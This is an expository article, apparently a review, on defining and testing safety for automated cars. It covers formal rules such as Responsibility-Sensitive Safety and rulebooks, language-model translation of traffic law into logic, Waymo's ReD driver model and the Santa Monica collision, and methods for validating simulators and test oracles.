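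The original 2021 text, in a copy held by the legal research service Lexploria, also sets a minimum following distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h. With the parameters used earlier, RSS would require 30 m at that speed if b_r were 4 and 17 m if it were 6. The UN's figure falls between the two, and no single one of the three is correct.

### When rules conflict

Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule. Suppose it comes upon an obstacle too late to stop, and can avoid it only by crossing a double line. A test oracle that requires full compliance would fail the car whatever it did.

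Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the rulebooks their company, nuTonomy, used in its self-driving cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a manoeuvre breaks it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, this might be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it might be the energy the impact transfers to their bodies. A rulebook ranks the rules. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule on road markings, the car will cross a line to avoid a collision.

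The rulebook's ranking can be incomplete. When a car passes a stationary vehicle, it may have to choose between leaving plenty of room and staying in its lane. If the rulebook does not rank those two rules, either choice is acceptable and the manufacturer can decide. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability, after public discussion, and leave the rest to companies. NuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

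Under a strict ranking, the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If clearance ranks above progress, a car will wait indefinitely behind a parked van rather than pass it one centimetre too close. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the two rules the same rank and adding their scores, but then someone has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a centimetre of clearance.

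One of nuTonomy's experiments shows how much a ranking can matter. The researchers gave the planning software false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and, with its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the software steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse than those that other drivers caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. The impact was faster, but it counted as less serious because the other driver was to blame. A legislature might have good reasons for such a ranking, since a car that swerves endangers people who have done nothing wrong. But the ranking is a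 moral decision, and Censi and colleagues are right that engineers should not make it.

### Driving badly within the rules

A car can satisfy a requirement to stay 2 m from pedestrians by staying parked. Adding "eventually reach the destination" rules that out, but still allows the car to drive there at walking pace and hold up everyone behind it.

The same problem affects RSS in a less obvious way. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different assumptions about their brakes and the road. It ranged from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent grip behind one that could hardly brake, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. With one setting for all conditions, a car would either leave hundreds of metres on a dry summer road or be unsafe in winter. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the research and employed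 one of the authors, so this criticism comes from people with an interest in the method's success. Copying average drivers doesn't solve the problem either. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies that fitted the parameters to recorded human driving and found that the results could be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small pieces, such as flat dry highway at a steady speed or a hill with patches of ice, and proving a safe gap for each. The car would switch to a more cautious piece even when the evidence is indirect. For example, a ball rolling into the street suggests that a child may follow, and a bridge may be icy when the air is near freezing. This would make the car much less timid, but each proof holds only while the car is in the piece it covers, and recognising the ice remains a matter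 of probability. Hasuo mentions another remedy, letting the car swerve as well as brake, which reduces the room it needs because it has more ways to escape.

The opposite complaint is that a car can satisfy the formula and still be in danger. Koopman and colleagues found that this can happen when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, and the front one is a loaded truck that can brake at only 3 m/s², while the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The truck takes so long to stop that the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the truck starts braking first, and the car closes in by 1.25 m before its speed drops to the truck's. A car following one metre behind would therefore hit the truck, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the truck's. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, so it was valid, but a developer who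 applied the formula outside that assumption would get an unsafe answer. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected version.

Correcting the formula won't help if the car misjudges the distance or fails to see the truck. The proofs also don't cover situations for which nobody has written a rule. Hasuo explains that researchers have to derive and prove RSS rules separately for each type of scenario, and that a complete set would take an enormous effort. He argues that an incomplete set still protects the car in the scenarios it covers, and that a proven rule stays proven, so the collection can only grow. The parameters can still go out of date, however. If future cars brake harder than b_f, the theorem will remain correct, but its assumptions will no longer match real traffic.

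*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can hold a vehicle responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped other road users. RSS can also clear a vehicle that could have prevented a crash. If a truck approaches a slow-moving car too fast from behind, the car could often prevent a crash by speeding up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left this duty out of the proper response, because the car might then have to accelerate for the truck and brake for the car ahead at the same moment. Without such conflicts, a program can check each neighbouring vehicle separately and apply the most cautious result, which keeps the calculation fast and the proof manageable. The fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so safely, covers some of these cases,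 but a car that carries on and gets hit has still kept its distance correctly.

Regulators that adopt formal rules have good reason to limit crash rates as well, even though crash rates take far longer to measure. Counting all crashes, regardless of fault, would reveal whether other drivers keep hitting a car. Regulators could detect a car that drives too slowly by also limiting the delays it causes.

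## Can AI write or learn the safety definition?

Someone has to write a traffic rule in an exact form before a computer can check whether a car follows it, and a traffic code contains many rules. AI might reduce this work by translating existing law into logic or by inferring rules from recordings of people driving. A simulated human driver could also serve as the standard in situations that no rule covers.

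### One rule, two meanings

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024), in *TR2MTL*, used language models to translate German and international traffic rules into a temporal logic with time limits. In one of their examples, a car that wants to overtake should signal beforehand for t seconds. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

G (overtake → P≤t signal)

G means "always", and the arrow means "if … then". The researchers define P≤t to mean that something was true at some moment in the past t seconds. So whenever the car overtakes, its indicator must have been on at some moment in the past t seconds. The written rule is stricter, because it requires the indicator to be on for all of that time.

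Suppose t is three seconds. A car that flashes its indicator for half a second and pulls out two seconds later breaks the rule but satisfies the formula. So does a car that starts signalling just as it pulls out. Both cars would violate a formula that used an operator meaning "at every moment in the past t seconds". A program that checked millions of overtakes against the weaker formula would report too few violations, and its output would not reveal the mistake.

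Manas and colleagues, not a language model, made this mistake in a formula they wrote as a worked example for the models to imitate. Anyone who marked a model's answers against that formula would penalise the correct, stricter version.

Formulas that are too strict are easier to catch. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) report that a model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as "a and b always hold". If the rule were "whenever a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, the car is stationary", that formula would fail every car on an empty road, and someone would soon notice. A formula that is too lenient lets cars pass, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

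### How accurate are the translations?

Language models are now the most common tool for translating natural language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). In an early test, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences that would be hard for a model to translate. The better of their two models translated 16 of the 36 sentences correctly. Their program shows which words produced each piece of the formula, so a user can correct one piece without rewriting the rest. With up to three rounds of corrections, it translated 31 correctly.

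GPT-4 scored about 73% on traffic rules when Manas and colleagues gave it examples that spelled out the reasoning step by step, and 44% when the examples did not. Most of the errors involved logical connectives or the names of conditions. The researchers had also made the task easier by replacing some vague phrases in the law. For instance, they changed a duty to keep the vehicle under control into a speed below a stated maximum, so the model did not have to make that legal interpretation itself.

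In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) kept the rules' vagueness. They had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. It translated 15 correctly when prompted to describe the traffic scene first, and 12 when given only examples. The two methods' results differed on only five rules, so chance could easily explain the gap.

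Their errors are more informative than their totals. One rule covers drivers in a lane for going straight or turning left. Given examples, the model wrote "and" instead of "or", so a program could wrongly ignore lanes meant only for going straight. Where the law required a safe distance, the model tended to create a condition called "safe distance" and leave it undefined. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the standard depends largely on the numbers, so a translation without them leaves out most of the rule.

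The most encouraging results come from *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), which tested seven models on 500 expert-written requirements for driver-assistance systems, drones, automated guided vehicles and smart homes. The best models translated about 89% correctly on the first attempt, and the newest did no better than its predecessor. Ye and Yin attribute this limit to requirements that leave out thresholds and triggers, which no translator can recover.

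Their remedy is to translate each formula back into plain English for the user to check. In one case, the user wanted a blind to stay closed for five minutes. A small model wrote "eventually" instead of "always", so closing the blind for only an instant would have satisfied the formula. The user saw this in the English version and objected, and the model corrected the formula.

With this feedback, the four strongest models reached 98% to 99.2%. In these tests, a language model stood in for the user, accepting formulas and writing corrections. Experts confirmed 629 of the 634 accepted formulas, which is strong evidence that this stand-in seldom accepted a wrong one. In a separate trial, real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, and in over 90% of sessions with the four strongest models, but their acceptance shows only that they liked the English version.

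A regulator would find the method harder to use because no single person can say what a legislature meant by "due care", whereas the person who wants the blind closed knows what they meant.

Tools can also score well because a test leaves out part of the task. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most studies avoid measured quantities, physical units and numerical thresholds, which are common in driving rules. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) notes that some tools start with a dictionary that links phrases to logical symbols, and warns that existing evaluations can be misleading.

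*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models had persistent trouble with permissions, exclusions and distinctions between roles, even in short sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that models were good at picking out individual conditions but struggled to combine them. Right-of-way rules depend on permissions, exclusions, roles and combined conditions, so an expert should check every formula against example situations, including some that the formula should reject.

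### Hazards that no rule mentions

Translation starts from a written rule, but no traffic code contains every requirement a driving system needs. Engineers use hazard analysis to look for the missing ones. They list the ways the system could cause harm, work out what could lead to each one, and write a requirement to prevent it. Near a school, the hazards might include a child hidden by a parked van, or a crossing guard whose signal contradicts the traffic light.

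A language model can quickly draft a list of hazards, and experts can strike out the wrong entries, but omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a model proposes 40 hazards and experts accept 36 of them, or 90%. If a separate team working without the model finds those 36 and another 24, the model has missed 40% of the known hazards. A trial that reported only the acceptance rate would not reveal these omissions. Experts who use such a tool should therefore finish their own list before they see the model's.

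### Learning rules from recorded driving

A program can also infer rules from what drivers do. One method assumes that drivers want to save time but face restrictions that the program isn't given. If nobody takes an option that would save time, the program infers that something forbids it.

Suppose a driver at a stop sign can go straight through, roll through slowly and lose two seconds, or stop completely and lose five. In the program's model, the probability of each choice is proportional to e^(−d/2), where d is the delay in seconds. With no restrictions, the model predicts that 69% of drivers would go straight through, 25% would roll and 6% would stop. But in recordings of 100 drivers, 80 roll, 20 stop and none go straight through.

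That would be almost impossible if going straight through were allowed, so the program adds a rule against it. It now predicts that 82% of drivers will roll and 18% will stop. This is very close to the recordings, so the program doesn't add a rule against rolling, even though the law requires a full stop. The method has correctly found the rule that drivers follow, but that rule differs from the law. For the same reason, it wouldn't learn a rule against common speeding.

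Rare events can produce the opposite mistake. If no recorded driver ever crossed a double line to avoid a child, the program may learn a rule that always forbids crossing. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) note in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that driving datasets often contain too little safety-critical behaviour for a model to learn how people avoid collisions.

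Engineers could limit the damage by building the legal rules into the program and having it learn only what the law leaves open, such as how much room drivers usually give a cyclist. Even then, someone has to decide whose driving the program should learn from.

### A simulated driver from Waymo and Delft

Schumann and colleagues built their model, which Waymo calls ReD (short for Reference Driver), from research on human perception and decision-making instead of training it on recordings. *Nature Communications* published the work in June 2026. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo and the others at Delft University of Technology. Waymo presents ReD as a general model that can brake, swerve or do both, whereas the driver models in UN Regulation No. 157 are for motorways.

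ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. Surprise here includes anything far from what they expect and prefer to experience. A driver expects to stay in lane and arrive safely. When an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, a crash becomes likely, and the driver looks for a plan that makes a safe arrival likely again.

The model estimates another car's distance and speed from what a driver could see, using the angle the car fills in the driver's view and the rate at which that angle grows. For a car straight ahead, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the closing speed divided by the square of the distance, so a car twice as far away must approach four times as fast to produce the same growth rate. ReD does not register growth below a set threshold.

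ReD then simulates many paths that the other car might take. At first it favours paths that follow the rules of the road, because a driver who prepared for every possible swerve could hardly pass an oncoming car. Once the other car breaks a rule, ReD gives more weight to paths that break rules.

At each step, ReD scores how badly its current plan is likely to turn out and adds that score to a running total of surprise. When the total reaches a threshold, ReD samples a limited number of new plans and chooses the one with the lowest "expected free energy". Expected free energy falls when a plan maintains speed, stays in lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, keeps a safety margin, and prevents a collision or makes it less severe. It also falls when a plan would provide useful information.

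In one simulation, two cars were travelling 1.5 seconds apart at 15 m/s when the one in front braked hard. ReD took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move its simulated foot to the brake, for a total reaction time of 1.4 seconds. This time varies with the situation, whereas the fuzzy model in Regulation 157 always takes the same time to react.

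### How closely does ReD match people?

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human drivers in three situations. In one, a car ahead braked, and ReD followed trends similar to published averages of how quickly and how hard people brake. In another, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane. The human data for this came from a University of Leeds simulator study, with 21 or 22 responses to each of three versions. When the other car cut across steeply or only partly entered the lane, most people escaped by steering. When it headed straight at them, most people crashed, and ReD crashed in about 82% of its runs. ReD's timing matched less well. When the other car only partly entered the lane, ReD typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

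The researchers had tuned ReD by hand to fit those two situations, so the third is a better test. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right on red into the driver's path, either after stopping or without stopping, and 26 people faced each version. With no further tuning, ReD's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. Like the human drivers, ReD avoided most crashes when the other car had stopped and often crashed when that car had not. When the car did not stop, ReD crashed slightly less often than people did. This may be because ReD does not model distraction, while about a tenth of the people hit the car without reacting at all.

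This is good evidence that ReD reproduces typical reactions to another driver's mistake, but it is not evidence about pedestrians, because all three situations involved two vehicles. It also gives little support to active inference in particular. When the researchers removed the part of the score that rewards gathering information, ReD's behaviour in these tests barely changed, and they acknowledge that the remaining model resembles an existing engineering method. The gradual build-up of surprise mattered far more. Without it, ReD reacted much too quickly and avoided crashes that human drivers had.

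### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries. These preliminary findings come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

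Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was moving at under 6 mph when it hit her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo did not name the model in that post. It was probably NIEON, an older Waymo model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. It is unlikely to have been ReD, because *Nature Communications* did not accept the ReD paper until May. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react, whereas ReD also models what they would do next.

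Outsiders can check only whether the two speeds are plausible. If both drivers braked at 7 metres per second every second, the modelled human would have started braking about 2.3 metres later than the car, or 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could easily react that much faster than an attentive person. But the post gives no reaction times, braking rates or calculation, and the NTSB's preliminary findings include no impact speed or comparison with a human driver. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls on Waymo to share the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged.

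The main criticism is that the comparison begins too late. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that models like NIEON measure the response to a visible danger and ignore the caution a driver should have shown beforehand. A child stepping out between cars is predictable at school drop-off, and he thinks a careful driver would have adjusted to that risk. He makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who had just seen someone park might have slowed down or moved over.

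Waymo's figures show how much the approach speed matters. With constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from about 16 mph, because 17² − 6² is roughly 16². If the Waymo had been going 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, and the girl had appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her.

A human with slower reactions than the car could have done as well. If the car took half a second to react, the modelled human took 0.8 seconds, and a person with that reaction time could have stopped from 13 mph. NHTSA has also opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" as it approached, given that it was near a school with children about (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

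Koopman also objects to companies calling crashes unavoidable based on their own narrow models. In this case, Waymo supplied the car, the model and the favourable comparison. The company has released ReD's research code, which makes the model easier to examine. The licence permits research and published benchmarking but not commercial use. However, outsiders would also need Waymo's recordings of a particular crash to rerun it.

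Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. If so, it could answer part of Koopman's criticism. But all three comparisons with human drivers began with another vehicle creating the danger, so they did not test that ability.

### How people drive and how machines should

Waymo describes ReD as a careful, competent driver, but the researchers fitted it to the behaviour of people in driving studies, many of whom crashed. When they let ReD consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in about 52% of encounters with the car heading straight at it, down from about 82%. The new version drives better, but the human data show that the original behaves more like people. An automated car that crashed in 70% of such encounters would do better than the original but worse than the new version. The human data can't determine which version a regulator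 should require.

The Santa Monica street raises the same kind of question. Recordings could show how fast people usually drive past a queue of parents' cars, and simulations could estimate the risk to children at each speed. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 takes about four seconds longer. A legislature or public agency should decide whether the lower risk is worth that delay. If it sets a speed limit beside such queues, a language model can translate the rule without having to interpret "appropriate caution".

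## How can an automated tester itself be validated?

A precise definition of safety is little use if the program that applies it is unreliable. Suppose a robot tester runs 100,000 versions of the pedestrian crossing and reports no failures. This result could mislead a regulator in four ways. The simulated brakes might be better than the real ones. The tester might never have generated the version in which the car fails. The test oracle might have passed a run that a competent examiner would have failed. Or every result might be correct but not justify approving the car, because all the runs took place in daylight and the car will also drive at night.

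Each possibility needs its own check. Engineers can compare the simulator with a physical car, test the generator on known faults, and compare the oracle's verdicts with those of human experts. They then have to ask whether the results, even if accurate, justify the conclusion someone wants to draw.

### From the simulator to the track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests with a real car. They built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. Their program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run failed if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of the 1,294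 simulated runs failed.

The researchers chose two cases that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but were close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. On the track, they used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system, and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. The car failed in five of eight runs of the failing cases, hitting the dummy in one of them. It passed in 14 of 15 runs of the passing cases. In the run that failed, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulation but only 1.94 metres on the track.

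If the simulator's results were unrelated to what happened on the track, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. The simulator was therefore a useful guide to which cases to test on the track. Track tests take a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. But eight runs are too few to estimate precisely what share of simulated failures recur on the track. The 95% interval is about 24% to 91%, and it should be wider because the eight runs came from only two cases.

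The experiment is even less informative about failures that the simulator missed. Simulated passes outnumbered failures by about 50 to one. If only 2% of the passing cases would have failed on the track, the simulator missed about 25 failures, almost as many as it reported. Five track runs of the comfortable cases are too few to detect a rate that low.

Results also varied between runs on the track. In five runs of one case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation probably arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore put the timings from several track runs back into the simulator and simulated each run five times. They measured the largest mismatch between two paths, counting a difference of one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on average, and the repeated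 simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The recordings also suggested why the car had failed. Its perception software lost track of the dummy for at least a second before the collision. In four of the other five failures, the planning software kept switching between waiting for the pedestrian and going ahead. A simulator that gave the car exact positions might have reproduced the planning failures, but not the perception failure that caused the collision.

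### When simulators disagree

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than using a track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested lane-keeping software in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same software stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. When the researchers searched for failures in a single simulator, only 47% of those they found were independent of the simulator. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%. They treat a failure in all three simulators as a defect in the software. But three simulators can share a simplification, so confirming the defect would still take a physical test.

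Commercial simulators can disagree too. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of driver-assistance software in two of them, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes the agreement between the two simulators' results as low.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared fast, simple simulators with slower ones that model physics in much more detail. They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds and report that the verdicts matched in 78.5% for Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware, and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a path planner. The paper's other figures imply that these two percentages are swapped. Its text and figures also conflict on whether the simple simulators mostly missed failures or mostly raised false alarms. Whichever account is correct, at most about a quarter of the failures in one kind of simulator were also failures in the other.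 The agreement looks high only because most scenarios were harmless. A program that always answered "pass" would have matched the detailed simulators more often than the simple simulators did.

Sorokin and colleagues then trained a program to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two simulators would agree. Their search used the simple simulator only when the predicted chance of agreement was above 80%. In the same time, it found about twice as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, which helps engineers looking for faults. But when the researchers used the detailed simulator to rerun a sample of tests that had passed in the simple one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario, so a regulator could not count those passes as evidence of safety.

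The same test in a single simulator can also pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Engineers call such a test flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, because of bugs and the way the simulator draws images. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports only 1% to 5% for a different set of tests, depending on what counted as a failure. Other causes include rounding in physics calculations and delays in messages between programs, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

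Repeating a test helps catch intermittent failures if testers run it enough times. If a car fails a test in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers also need to check that each run contained what it was supposed to. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many pedestrians and vehicles it actually places in a scene. A car could therefore pass a pedestrian test because the pedestrian never appeared.

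### Planting faults for the tester to find

Nobody knows how many faults a commercial driving system contains, so nobody can calculate what share a tester has found. Engineers can instead plant faults of their own and count how many the tester catches. Programmers call this mutation testing and have long used it on ordinary software.

If a tester catches 18 of 20 planted faults, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take roughly 140 planted faults.

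Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposes planting faults in the messages that pass between the parts of a driving system. For example, an engineer might delete a pedestrian from the perception software's output for one second. Shin would choose these faults by hazard analysis, so that each represents a plausible way for the system to become dangerous.

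In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out, the sound car, travelling at 50 km/h, stops in just under 21 metres. The faulty car loses the pedestrian for the first second, so it travels almost 14 metres further and needs about 35. Both cars stop in time for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and both hit one who is 15 metres ahead. Only a test with the pedestrian between about 21 and 35 metres ahead reveals the fault. A falsification program that concentrated on the shortest distances could report thousands of collisions without distinguishing the faulty car from the sound one.

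Some planted faults are harmless because another part of the system compensates for them. If the lidar still detects a pedestrian whom the camera software has missed, the car may drive exactly as before. Such faults shouldn't count as misses when scoring the tester. Shin suggests treating a fault as harmless if it never changes the car's steering or acceleration in any of the tests. But a dangerous fault can also have no effect if the tests are poor. Suppose engineers plant 30 faults. The tester catches 18, two change the driving without causing danger in any test, and ten have no effect. Under Shin's rule, the tester scores 18 out of 20, or 90%. If those ten faults are dangerous in fog and the tester never generates fog, the correct score is 18 out of 30, or 60%. A safer method would be to plant only faults that somebody has already shown can make the car fail.

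A high score also matters only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Mutation testing assumes that tests good at catching simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Experiments support this assumption for ordinary software, but Shin lists it as an open question for driving systems, where accidents often come from several parts interacting. Shin's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. It also calls for a public catalogue of real driving faults, like the one for the programming language Java. Engineers could then reintroduce faults that developers had already repaired, such as Autoware freezing at a small roundabout. Those faults would be realistic, though the catalogue would lean towards the kinds that existing methods can find.

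Planting faults in messages requires access to the system's internal workings, which a regulator may not have. The regulator could instead calibrate its tester on an open system such as Autoware, but it would have to assume that the tester works as well on a commercial car.

### What full coverage leaves out

Coverage measures how much of something a set of tests has tried. For ordinary software, this is often the share of program instructions the tests have executed. Researchers have proposed a similar measure for neural networks, based on which artificial neurons the tests activate. Shin objects that both measures treat components separately and give little information about how the components work together.

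For scenarios, a tester can measure coverage by dividing each parameter into ranges and counting the combinations it has tried. In the crossing example, ten ranges of walking speed and ten of departure time make 100 combinations, and 100 well-chosen tests cover them all. If somebody adds the height of the sun, also in ten ranges, the same tests cover at most 10% of the combinations. Adding whether the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle halves that maximum to 5%. A coverage figure applies only to the parameters on the list, so a tester can reach 100% by leaving out the difficult ones.

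A tester also needs to cover different road layouts. Li and colleagues note that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so a tester that chooses routes at random will rarely pick one with a roundabout.

Coverage also relies on one test representing many similar situations. Li and colleagues found that this failed in a simple case for seven of their eight autopilots. They checked whether a car that starts braking at 27.5 metres per second stops at least as well as one that has slowed to that speed while braking from 30 (108 km/h). Apollo needed 26 metres more when it started braking at 27.5 than when it reached that speed while already braking, and Autoware needed 22 metres more.

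Li and colleagues attribute this to poor design, but reaction time may be a more ordinary explanation. A car that has just begun still has to get through its reaction time, which a car already braking has done. At 27.5 metres per second, 26 metres is about 0.95 seconds of travel and 22 metres is 0.8. Delays of that length would produce the same figures even in a perfectly consistent system. The warning to testers still holds, because two cars at the same place and speed may be in different states, and a coverage measure that records only place and speed will treat them as the same.

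### Checking the oracle against people

A conventional simulator can detect a collision with little risk of error, but most other verdicts depend on a threshold that somebody chose. The GoMentum experiment, for example, used a 2.5-metre rule measured from the car's centre, which was 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. A pedestrian at the limit was therefore about 40 cm from the bumper if directly in front, but about 1.5 metres from the door if at the side. Fremont and colleagues reviewed the track runs that broke the rule and judged that some were not near-collisions.

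Finer judgements, such as who caused a crash, are harder to write as a formula, and some researchers now use language models to make them. Li and colleagues call this promising but warn that the models' judgements can differ from people's, which may lead a tester to pass a bad system or fail a good one.

An engineer could measure the difference by asking experts to judge recorded drives without seeing the program's verdicts. The obvious summary, the percentage of drives on which the program and the experts agree, is a poor one. Suppose the experts find fault with 50 of 1,000 drives. A program that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time. So does a program that catches 40 of the 50 bad drives and wrongly fails 40 good ones. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

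κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side finds fault. The program that passes everything scores 0, and the other scores 0.59. Kappa still doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, which matter differently to a regulator, so it is better to report each separately.

The experts also need to judge drives that the program passed, because these include the dangerous ones it missed. In this example, the second program passes 920 drives, of which ten are bad, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one bad drive.

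Human experts are also an imperfect standard. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* notes that their judgements depend heavily on experience and can be subjective. Several experts should therefore judge each drive independently. If they often disagree about what a careful driver would have done, the standard is unclear, and a program's verdicts on those cases are neither right nor wrong.

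### From test results to a verdict

Even a tester that passed all these checks could lead a regulator to the wrong conclusion. This is the main concern of Li and colleagues' 2025 critique. They object to impossible tests, which cause what they call false rejection, and to tests that are too easy, which cause false acceptance.

Counts from earlier work show how common false rejection could be. In one study that placed other vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, those vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. Other vehicles were also to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents found by the program AV-Fuzzer and ten of the 31 found by the program DriveFuzz. Duplicates inflate the totals further. A program called DoppelTest produced 52 accidents, but only four were distinct.

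Li and colleagues illustrate false acceptance with a car joining a main road while another vehicle approaches at the same speed. If each vehicle needs a clear zone of five metres on either side of the merging point, they can collide only if their distances from that point differ by ten metres or less. If a tester picks this difference at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores the other vehicle will pass 90% of the tests.

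The researchers avoided both errors in their own tests by calculating which distances make the decision difficult. The car has to give way to a vehicle approaching at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond. If the car needs four seconds to reach the point where the paths meet and the speed limit is 15 metres per second, it can go first only if the approaching vehicle is at least 60 metres away and there is room to stop before the stationary vehicle. The researchers then varied both distances around the calculated limits.

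All eight autopilots did badly. At intersections with yield signs, seven failed between 47.5% and 71.5% of the tests by misjudging when there was still time to go. Five of the eight had the failures on easier tests mentioned earlier, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the situations where they happened. These five included all four systems that drive with a single AI model, but only one of the four built from separate modules. One AI system, LMDrive, merged safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but stopped and waited when the researchers added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first, which should have made no difference.

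These failure rates, like those from other deliberately hard tests, are not accident rates. Some failures on the easier tests may also be flaky results, since variation between repeated runs can produce rates of a few per cent. All eight systems are openly available ones, so commercial cars may behave more consistently.

Other parts of the critique go too far. Li and colleagues would not blame a car for hitting a vehicle that unexpectedly runs a stop sign. But good drivers avoid many crashes that would have been someone else's fault, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires automated systems to do the same where they safely can. A tester that left out all rule-breaking would never have found that Autoware hit most of the oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane. Li and colleagues also dismiss accident counts per mile as superficial, because a car can cover long distances without meeting any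 difficulty. But an accident rate should include uneventful miles, which mislead only if the car will later drive on harder roads than those where the rate was measured.

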